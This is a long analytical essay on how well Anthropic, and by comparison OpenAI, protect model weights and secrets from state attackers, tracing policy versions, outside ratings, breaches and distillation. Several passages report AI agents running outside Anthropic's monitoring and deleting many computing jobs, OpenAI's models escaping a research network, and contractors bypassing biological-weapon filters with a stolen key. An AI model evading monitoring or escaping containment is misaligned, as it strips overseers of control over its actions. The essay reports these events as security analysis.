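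Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, said that the company applied its ASL-3 protections wherever it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers, but he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's safety policy, said that the attack Habryka described was out of scope because of the 14 May change. He counted people at a cloud company who had authorised access as insiders, citing a US government definition of insider threats. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

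Habryka objected that most readers would take "insider" to mean someone who worked for Anthropic. He thought Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas he and others had expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

The footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access to *systems that process* weights, which a data-centre technician may have without permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky said he had instead been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the footnote was worded as it was. On his reading, the technician is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic does have to stop him. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to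 steal the weights, but he was not confident.

So the two men never agreed on who counts as an insider, or on whether a cloud company's staff could succeed. In its May report, Anthropic had required its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and a record of who accessed what. That supports Clinton's reply, but it does not show how well the controls would work if a partner's executives told staff to get round them. Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

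Habryka's argument applies to Chinese espionage even if no American cloud company would ever steal Anthropic's weights. A Chinese intelligence service could try to recruit the same technicians, and the more people can reach the machines, the better its chances of finding one who will help. If one person in a thousand were willing, a figure invented here for illustration, the probability of at least one willing person among 75 would be 1 − 0.999^75, or about 7 percent. Among 2,500 people it would be about 92 percent. A willing technician would still have to get past the guards, logs and locks, but a company that wants to keep a state away from its weights has to count everyone who can get near the machines, however its policy classifies them.

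### A standard built for a different danger

Anthropic can reply to critics who bring up China that it designed the standard to keep dangerous models from small groups seeking weapons of mass destruction. A terrorist group cannot carry out the operations that the standard leaves out. China has its own scientists and laboratories, so it gains little from a model that mostly helps beginners. For this danger, it made sense to stop gangs and terrorists first and leave intelligence services for later.

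The reply refutes the charge that Anthropic misrepresented its security. Anthropic announced that its controls were meant primarily to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, and Perrigo reported that the company still considered itself vulnerable to state attacks, so nobody who read either account could think Anthropic was promising to keep China out.

But accepting this reply means conceding that the standard was not designed to protect an American lead, and in May 2025 Anthropic had no stronger one in force. Amodei was arguing that AI would decide the balance of power, while Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks from its standard, reasoning that its model would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. These positions are compatible if Amodei meant future systems and the policy covered present ones, and he had said that the models of the time were not yet dangerous. They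 remain compatible only if Anthropic strengthens its security before its models begin to matter in a contest between states.

Theft by a state could also lead to the danger the standard was meant to prevent. Once a foreign agency has a copy, the weights are only as secure as that agency's computers. A second thief or a careless official could pass the model on to the kind of group Kaplan was worried about. The risk was probably small for Opus 4, but the exclusion is based on what the first thief would do with the model and doesn't account for anyone who gets it afterwards.

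Anthropic planned to address state attackers at the next level, ASL-4. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher needed only ASL-3 security. Anthropic required ASL-4 security once a model could compress about two years of AI progress into one, and expected to require it for a model that substantially helped a state's weapons programme.

Many models that would be very useful to China fall between those two research thresholds. For example, a developer that used a model that makes AI progress 50 percent faster would make 18 months of progress at the old pace in one year, gaining six months on a rival without it. Lohn put China's usual distance behind the United States at about half a year, so a year with the model would roughly double the lead. If China stole the model at the start, it could speed up its own work as far as its supply of chips allowed,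 and much of that gain would disappear. Amodei's argument implies that this model needs protection from Chinese intelligence, but version 2.2 would have let Anthropic guard it under a standard that doesn't cover such attackers.

Anthropic told Perrigo that it aimed to have defences that could deter states by the time it needed ASL-4. It never published a full ASL-4 standard under this policy, and in February 2026 it replaced the plan with a recommendation that the whole industry adopt roughly SL4 security for the most capable models.

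## Anthropic's 2026 policy on protection against states

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy opened with a promise that the company would not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risks acceptably low. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do, and it put protection against state attackers in the second group.

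### A plan for the company and advice for the industry

The main table of the new policy has three columns. The first lists dangerous abilities a model might have, the second gives Anthropic's own plan for each, and the third gives "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic uses these recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

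The table below compares the security parts of the two new columns with version 2.2.

| What the model can do | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic's own plan since February 2026 | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
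| Help capable teams make novel chemical or biological weapons | ASL-4 security expected, for a model that substantially helped a state's weapons programme | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | ASL-4 security, once a model could compress two years of progress into one | "Moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and closer records of AI development | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |

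Anthropic asks more of itself than of the industry in the first row, but less in the other two, which are the rows relevant to China. Amodei thought that models that automate research could make a temporary lead permanent. Anthropic's own definition of this danger includes "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power".

The old policy was stricter in those two rows, but it is hard to say by how much, because it bound Anthropic to meet an ASL-4 standard that the company had not yet written and never published in full. The new policy names a published level but does not bind Anthropic to reach it.

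SL4 may also be too low for the stated aim. For models that automate research, Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not make anyone, "including those backed by top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 protects only against a leading state's routine operations. By Amodei's reasoning, a model that could decide the balance of power would be one of China's top priorities, and protecting it would therefore call for SL5.

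Anthropic says developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and that members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. American companies might therefore need less security if China joined an enforced agreement, but until it does, Anthropic's rule seems to call for more than SL4.

### The version now in force

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on a page last updated on 2 December. The passages on SL4 are the same as in version 3.0, but Anthropic has changed the definitions of the abilities that trigger them.

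Under version 3.0, the row on novel weapons covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team with expert backing. Since May, it has covered only models that could replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to making such weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz called this a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would overlook other ways a model might help.

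The research threshold has become much more detailed. In version 3.0 a model crossed it by being able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial reason.

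Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic's example is a field in which computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple every year, so together they improve ninefold. At double the rate, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic also does not count the threshold as met when AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays steady or slows because research is getting harder. This makes sense for detecting runaway acceleration, but it is a poor measure of what a thief would gain. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its old pace and AI tools restored it. Anthropic would see steady progress, so the threshold would not be met, yet a Chinese developer without comparable tools could double its pace by stealing the model, to the extent its chips allowed.

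On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American investors that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this judgement on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." METR, a research organisation that assesses AI risks, had reviewed the company's evidence from the summer in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

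Under version 2.2, which put the burden of proof on Anthropic, this much doubt would probably have required ASL-4 security. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to reach SL4. It triggers the research projects and record-keeping that the policy assigns to Anthropic itself, and it can require an outside review of the company's next Risk Report, its regular public account of its models' dangers.

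Mowshowitz wrote that he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects Anthropic to change a threshold or find another way round it if a model that seems harmless technically crosses it, and to be careful with a model that seems dangerous even if it hasn't crossed one. He would still prefer the company to honour thresholds that now look misplaced, since the original idea was to agree in advance on what would happen if a model reached them.

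### Three promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic did keep some conditional commitments. In an appendix to the policy, it says what it will do in three situations:

1. **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has developed a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it has such an argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
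2. **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.
3. **A competitor has found a better precaution.** If Anthropic could adopt the precaution at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

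"Highly capable" corresponds to the research threshold, for which the recommendations include security at about SL4. The first promise is therefore the closest Anthropic comes to binding itself to protection against states. It also writes into the company's rules Amodei's stated purpose for a lead, having time to be careful.

Anthropic's promise to delay is worth more if its weights are secure, because the promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If a Chinese agency copied the model and Anthropic found out, the lead would shrink and the duty to delay might end, just when a less careful developer had acquired the same model. If Anthropic did not find out, it would keep waiting because it believed it was still ahead.

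The promise probably does not apply now. Anthropic's November filing suggests that the company has or expects to have a highly capable model. But the promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and OpenAI, which released Astra in September, is too close for that.

The other two promises require Anthropic to know how good its competitors' precautions are. It can judge some kinds of safety work because companies publish them. Security is harder to compare because describing defences in detail helps attackers, so each company could be waiting for evidence that the others have good reason to withhold.

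Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover. Anthropic did so on 30 November, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Security goals with dates

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

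Anthropic's first two security goals were a set of "moonshot" research projects on defences against the strongest attackers and a broad programme of ordinary improvements called "leveling up across the board". By 2 April, it had chosen two moonshots. The first was a mock research environment with extreme security, to find out what working there would be like. The second was a way to prove that a model's output comes from the weights it is supposed to come from.

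On 5 May the company moved the deadline for the first phase of this research from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on the ordinary improvements first. It also said its initial discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. Such networks are central to SL5, RAND's highest security level, so Anthropic was doubting that it could reach that level in time.

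Anthropic was more hopeful by 19 October. It had built a prototype of its main workflows and systems under extreme security practices, and had run real workloads in it to measure the loss in productivity. It had also studied which systems would take longest to adapt to an isolated network, listed the controls it would need, and begun adding them to its working systems. It planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

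This is progress on the hardest part of the problem, but the prototype mainly tested whether people could still get their work done. Anthropic said it had not focused on equally strong physical security, and a network with no outside connection is still vulnerable to a recruited employee or an intruder in the building. The company judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, but it did not publish the loss of productivity it had measured. That figure would have been the most useful result for other developers and for anyone who wants to know whether high security is practical.

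For the second moonshot, Anthropic built a prototype that checks output from its live systems against a specific set of weights. It had also begun attaching digital signatures to the text passing between its internal systems, and these had already caught one rare, harmless error. The company said it wanted to be confident that nobody had tampered with its models' output. The check might also help against theft of the weights. An intruder could try to hide pieces of them in the text that a commercial model's servers constantly send out, but the altered text would not match what the model should have written.

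Anthropic has set a later deadline for the ordinary improvements. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of them by 1 July 2027, to greatly strengthen its systems against attempts to steal or tamper with its models. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying machines, because it was building more data centres of its own. Keeping the weights on its own sites could reduce its dependence on cloud providers' staff, the weakness that worried Habryka, but Anthropic would then have to guard the buildings itself.

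In the same roadmap, Anthropic says AI might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". The hardening may therefore come several months too late. Anthropic expects to finish most of its goals by the time research is automated, but general hardening is not among the examples it gives. If the November filing is right that the threshold has already been met, the deadline for hardening comes nearly eight months after it.

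These goals don't include a date for reaching SL4. Anthropic could meet them all on time and still be unable to say that it could probably stop a leading state's routine operations. Its early 2025 timetable had the same fault, though the company has since done some of the preparation that takes longest.

### What the August Risk Report leaves unprotected

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with an appendix on the security of its weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity review, the attackers out of scope were much the same as in 2025: sophisticated insiders, and states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet stop such attackers.

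So Anthropic's protection still went no further than the standard it had switched on for Claude Opus 4 15 months earlier, in May 2025, although its models had improved greatly. Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos 5 too good at finding ways to break into computers for general release. It sells the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block more of the dangerous requests. Because the two have identical weights and the filters are separate software, a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have the restricted model without those filters.

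Anthropic also had a stronger model, Model 2, which it used only internally. On a test of diagnosing real problems from the company's past research, Model 2 solved 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85 percent could replace its research staff. Mowshowitz thought Model 2 was probably the best model in the world and that its theft would be extremely bad, and he called ASL-3 protections "no good" for guarding it.

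Ai.rud.is reports three reasons why Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. The company is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, so attackers have more places to try. Its models are improving faster than the defences around them, which attracts more skilled attackers. The motive to steal is also growing because Anthropic is closing off other ways to access its models' capabilities.

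The last reason is that better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive. A Chinese developer that wants Claude's abilities can try distillation instead of theft, but Anthropic has made this harder by checking customers more carefully, keeping records of what they do and obscuring the model's reasoning. In Fable 5, for example, a smaller model rewrites much of the text that Fable produces between steps of a task, so that a rival learns less from it. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts, and found that the models gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking. It admitted that the defences were not yet very robust against deliberate attempts to get round them.

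Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that export controls make theft more tempting. Its two preferred policies for holding China back, restricting chips and reducing distillation, therefore both increase the pressure on its own security. A company campaigning for these policies should expect more attacks as they succeed, though that is no reason to abandon them.

The appendix lists ten controls, several of which Anthropic had already described in 2025, such as limits on outgoing data and two-person approval. Others include a new login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts and restrictions on where files may be stored. The public version omits caveats about six of the ten, without identifying the six. The omission is reasonable because those caveats would help an attacker, but it leaves readers unable to tell how fully the controls achieve their purpose.

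Anthropic deserves some credit for its openness about the gap. Ai.rud.is praised the company for naming theft by states as out of scope "rather than papering over it", and Mowshowitz, though he disliked the security, was grateful for the report as a whole. The claim that no developer can stop these attackers fits assessments the *Financial Times* reported in December, which rated both Anthropic and OpenAI no higher than SL3. This shared weakness makes Anthropic look less negligent than it would if a rival had done better, but it also gives China more than one poorly protected American model to target.

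### Does one company's effort matter?

Anthropic says it split the policy in two because of a collective-action problem. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research and influence the others. The company wrote in February that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

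The same reasoning can be applied to theft. A state that wants a leading American model needs only one, and will take it from whoever guards it worst. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and a state has an independent 50 percent chance of stealing each one. These figures are invented, but they show how the argument works:

| Security | Chance that the state gets at least one model |
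|---|---|
| All three companies at 50 percent | 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent |
| One company cuts its chance to 10 percent | 1 − 0.9 × 0.5² = 77.5 percent |
| All three cut their chance to 10 percent | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent |

A company that acts alone pays the full cost of excellent security but lowers the national risk by only 10 percentage points. If all three companies act, the risk falls by 60 points. If the thief gives up on the well-guarded company and puts more effort into the other two, acting alone reduces the risk even less.

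In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic used two measures of the danger from its models. The first is how much they add to the danger other developers' models already pose, and the second is how much danger there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic did. If one of three similar companies has weak security, the added danger is small by the first measure but large by the second. Anthropic judged the risks low in February and did not need to rely on the first measure. If it relies heavily on that measure to justify going ahead, its policy requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

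But the arithmetic works only if the three models are interchangeable. When one company is ahead, a thief can get the best model only from that company, so its security determines whether the theft succeeds. In the example, cutting that company's chance of theft from 50 to 10 percent would lower the chance that China gets the best model by the full 40 percentage points. Anthropic was plausibly in this position in August with Model 2. The argument about the least-protected company is weakest for a model that a company withholds because it is better than anything on sale.

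The argument is also weaker for algorithmic secrets. Two companies may have built equally strong models by different methods, so a thief who already has one company's secrets still gains from stealing the other's. Protecting these secrets well would be worthwhile even if every rival protected its own poorly.

A further objection is that stolen weights could help bring about the danger Anthropic says it fears. Its August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, says automated research could go wrong if, for example, an authoritarian regime built a self-reinforcing lead in AI and used it to wage war and watch its citizens. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If a company's weights end up in China, it has supplied the competitor it was trying to stay ahead of. Even if China would otherwise have stolen from OpenAI,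 that is a poor excuse for someone who regards the result as a threat to the world.

A developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead, which could leave the world worse off. Better security carries this risk only to the extent that it slows the company down. The collective-action problem is therefore a good reason for Anthropic not to promise to halt all work until it reaches SL4. It does not explain why the company has no target date for SL4, since it could set one and keep working in the meantime. The roadmap is meant for ambitious goals like this that are not binding promises.

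Anthropic could answer that any date would be a guess. RAND thought reaching the highest security level would probably require help from national security agencies, and a company can't schedule what a government will do. Anthropic has also chosen to work on the weakest points first, which may well stop more attacks next year than an isolated network would. These are reasonable grounds for a cautious timetable, but they concern feasibility and would apply equally if Anthropic had no competitors.

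Amodei believes that one company's good practices spread to others. In his November essay he described asking new recruits to tell the employers they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He wrote that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, one company's security does more good than the table suggests, because it leads other companies to improve theirs. But this only works for practices that recruits and customers can see, and they cannot see most of a company's security. Publishing a target level and an outside judgement of whether the company had reached it would make security visible enough to compete over, without telling attackers how it worked.

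The most direct solution is a rule that applies to every developer. Anthropic says in its policy that its recommendations would work best if third parties could decide which developers' safety arguments were good enough. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the companies building the most capable models should have to test for certain catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results. Such an agency could require SL4 of all these companies at once, so none would fall behind its American rivals by complying. Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. An auditor could check for protection against theft under the first two, but Amodei did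 not make it a separate principle.

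## Outside reviews and known breaches up to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each described their own security. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that outsiders had rated it at or just below SL3, which is too low to stop state attackers reliably.

### The December assessments

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Little is public about who the reviewers were or how they worked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards behind the rating. Anthropic disputed the characterisation of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the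 Financial Times report, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered its request for comment.

Brianna Rosen, one of two former American officials who spoke on the record, served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices. She said that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3" and that stopping a state as capable as China would take far more. According to Mehta, Rosen thought the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Rosen also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, much as Anthropic had asked in March 2025.

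Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), was harsher. She saw a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, and said they should "frankly be required to do a lot more". Security budgets would be the best test of this charge of neglect. The nearest public figure is the share of staff working on security that Anthropic published in May 2025, but it is weak evidence of whether the company spends enough to stop a state.

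The article appeared two days after the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt the world's data. According to Mehta, US officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A spy inside either company could therefore look for its models' discoveries as well as weights and training methods. Limits on outgoing data work well against the theft of terabytes of weights, but they would do little to protect a mathematical result that may fit in a few pages.

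### What a reviewer can learn from outside

An outsider can rule out a security level more easily than confirm one, because a single missing requirement can be enough to show that a company hasn't reached it. Anyone who reads Anthropic's public roadmap can see that the company is still preparing for isolated networks, which rules out SL5. Confirming even SL3 would mean checking inside the company that old permissions expire, that alarms go off, and that nobody has quietly exempted a team from the rules. A reviewer without that access may rate a company too low because it keeps some defences secret, or too high because the reviewer believes a flattering description.

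Anthropic's objection to the exact rating is therefore a good one, since only an inspection could settle whether the company is at SL3 or slightly below it. The objection is much weaker against the conclusion that Anthropic can't stop a leading state, because the company admitted this in its August Risk Report. Even the "just below" SL3 rating is roughly consistent with Anthropic's own documents, since its ASL-3 standard covers fewer insiders than SL3 does.

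The rating agrees with what Anthropic has itself admitted, which makes it more believable but less informative. If the reviewers relied heavily on what Anthropic had published, their assessment partly repeats the company's own account and shouldn't count as separate evidence. OpenAI has made no such detailed admission, so the public may learn more from the assessment of OpenAI but has less to check it against.

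Outside reviewers can also interview a company's insiders. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The Washington Times (2024) reported Gladstone's finding that some leading labs had pitiful protection against espionage. Insiders can reveal that staff ignore a company's rules. But people who talk to investigators may be unusually worried or unhappy, and most employees see only a small part of a company's defences.

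An actual attack gives firmer evidence about the systems the attackers reach. News emerged in September 2026 that three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude. Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, reports that they combined two flaws to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They spent less than $3,000 on AI use, told OpenAI what they had found, and received a $6,500 reward. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find its weaknesses.

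Hacktron's spending on AI was well within the budget of RAND's SL2 attackers, although the time of three skilled people is worth much more. The researchers did not report reaching any weights, which OpenAI may guard much better than its code. But they got into a place where algorithmic secrets might be found, as did a hacker who read employees' technical discussions in 2023. RAND's levels concern weights, so a company could deserve an SL3 rating and still lose such secrets to a much cheaper attack.

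### A stolen key and a stolen model

In Anthropic's best-known breach of 2026, unauthorised users gained access to a model but did not steal its weights. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. The group was not using it for cybersecurity, according to Kachwala (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and The Next Web reported that the company had seen no evidence that the problem had spread beyond those systems.

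Anthropic's August Risk Report describes what may well be the same incident, since the month, the model and the route through a supplier all match. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview with the filters against biological weapons switched off. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

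Those 90 minutes show how much better off a company is when a thief has only a key and not the weights. Every request made with a stolen key goes to the company's servers, so the company can cancel the key and may have a record of what the thief asked. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have ended the misuse, even after a tip.

Temporary access can still do lasting damage. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make another model measurably better at a high-risk skill. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks takes about one request every two minutes, which a simple program could send. There is no sign that the contractors tried this, but a Chinese intelligence service might have if it had held the same key.

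Such a service might not have needed to find a flaw, because about 50,000 people working for outside suppliers had access to Anthropic's models without the biological filters between May 2025 and April 2026. The suppliers, not Anthropic, vetted these workers, and the company later wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the suppliers. This access did not put the weights within reach, but it is a poor sign for a company that also depends on suppliers to protect them.

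### No confirmed theft by a state

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading American model. The breaches described above involved employees' discussions, code and access to models. Nobody has shown that a government was behind the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted.

The best-documented form of Chinese copying is distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web gives the alleged totals as more than 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 150,000 for DeepSeek. These campaigns are slight evidence that the three companies did not have Claude's weights, since a company that could run Claude on its own machines would have little reason to open thousands of false accounts. But a Chinese intelligence agency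 could hold a stolen copy without telling any of them.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. A company may never notice that someone has copied them. A state that has stolen a model gains by keeping quiet, because the company would otherwise look for the way in and close it. A company that notices may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did after the 2023 intrusion, and an intelligence agency that learns of the theft may classify the information to protect its source.

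The lack of public reports of a theft is more reassuring if thefts usually become public. To use invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and that the public would have heard of only one such theft in five. Having heard of none, that person should lower the estimate to (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26 percent. If the public would have heard of nine in ten, the estimate should fall to about 4 percent. The lower disclosure rate looks closer to the truth for thefts by a careful intelligence service.

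Anthropic's recent experience supports that pessimism. It discovered that contractors were misusing its key only through an outside tip. It also failed to notice for 11 months that the biological filters were off for its suppliers' traffic, because the setting that disabled them also disabled the record of what they would have caught. The company concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In a third case, it discovered that some AI agents were running outside its automated monitoring only when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is much easier to notice than someone copying a file.

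A well-designed test would be more reassuring than a lack of public reports. A company could have a trusted team try to smuggle out a dummy file the size of a real model, then publish whether the team succeeded and how long security staff took to notice. The test would be less informative about how well the company could stop a state's best hackers, because the testers may not know those hackers' methods.

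### Comparing a talkative company with a quiet one

Anthropic itself disclosed most of the embarrassing details about the company in this period. The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz found some of the new information alarming. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but was surprised that the company chose to describe them all.

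Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's security comes from news reports rather than the company. *The New York Times* revealed the 2023 intrusion. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), unnamed people close to the company disclosed its tighter rules in July 2025, which included stricter vetting of staff. OpenAI published its research controls in 2024 and described its own models' escape in 2026, but it has given outsiders less information about how it protects its weights.

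This difference distorts any count of known weaknesses. If two companies each had ten serious weaknesses, and one published eight while the other published two, a critic who counted the published ones would think the first company was four times as bad. If customers and lawmakers judged it that way, the first company would learn to publish less.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This suggests that some clusters may not have blocked outgoing traffic by default before then. OpenAI had described a similar rule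 for its research network two years earlier, in 2024, although that rule did not keep OpenAI's own models inside the network.

A fairer comparison gives most weight to evidence that doesn't depend on how much each company chooses to reveal.

| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the company says it can't yet stop | States with novel attacks, and sophisticated insiders | Not specified when it described its research controls in 2024 |
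| The company's latest account of how it protects weights | Ten controls, with caveats on six withheld | Encryption and tighter access for Astra, with few details |
| Breaches that outsiders revealed or carried out | Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The 2023 intrusion; Hacktron's attack, September 2026 |
| Assessments reported in December 2026 | At or just below SL3 | At or just below SL3 |

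Anthropic looks weaker in the first two rows mainly because it answered the question. The other two rows depend less on the companies' candour and give no good reason to rank either company above the other. A gap in OpenAI's column should count as unknown, not as a pass or a hidden failure.

Anthropic's openness doesn't clear it of neglect, because admitting a weakness doesn't fix it. OpenAI can fairly say that details would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding a rating without those details. The public could compare the two companies properly if both gave the same outside team the same access and let it publish the security level each had reached.

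## The reply that stolen weights would not hand China the lead

OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that even if Chinese spies copied the weights of a leading American model, China would gain much less than their critics fear. China might lack enough chips to run the model or the know-how to build on it, and the model would soon be out of date. In the retained-lead formula, each of these limits would lower u, the share of the lead that a successful theft erases. How far u falls depends mostly on what China wants the model for.

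### How many chips a stolen model needs

American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones. The United States has received 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies would have to run a stolen model on the same scarce supply of chips as everything else they run.

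Whether that matters depends on how many copies of the model China wants to run. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the size of their models secret, so a rough estimate has to borrow a size from elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model with downloadable weights, has 3 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The estimate assumes that:

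- the stolen model is the same size and each weight takes up one byte, so the files come to 3 terabytes;
- each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, like Nvidia's H200, so that 22 chips can just hold the weights and a group of 32 has room to work;
- each chip in the group contributes 100 tokens a second, shared among all the copies running at once;
- one copy writes 50 tokens a second, day and night.

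A group of 32 chips then generates 3,200 tokens a second and runs 64 copies of the model. Running 5,000 copies for hacking or AI research would take about 2,500 chips. Serving the public would take far more. If 500 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the service would have to generate 5 trillion tokens a day, or 58 million a second. That would take about 580,000 chips, plus extra capacity for busy hours.

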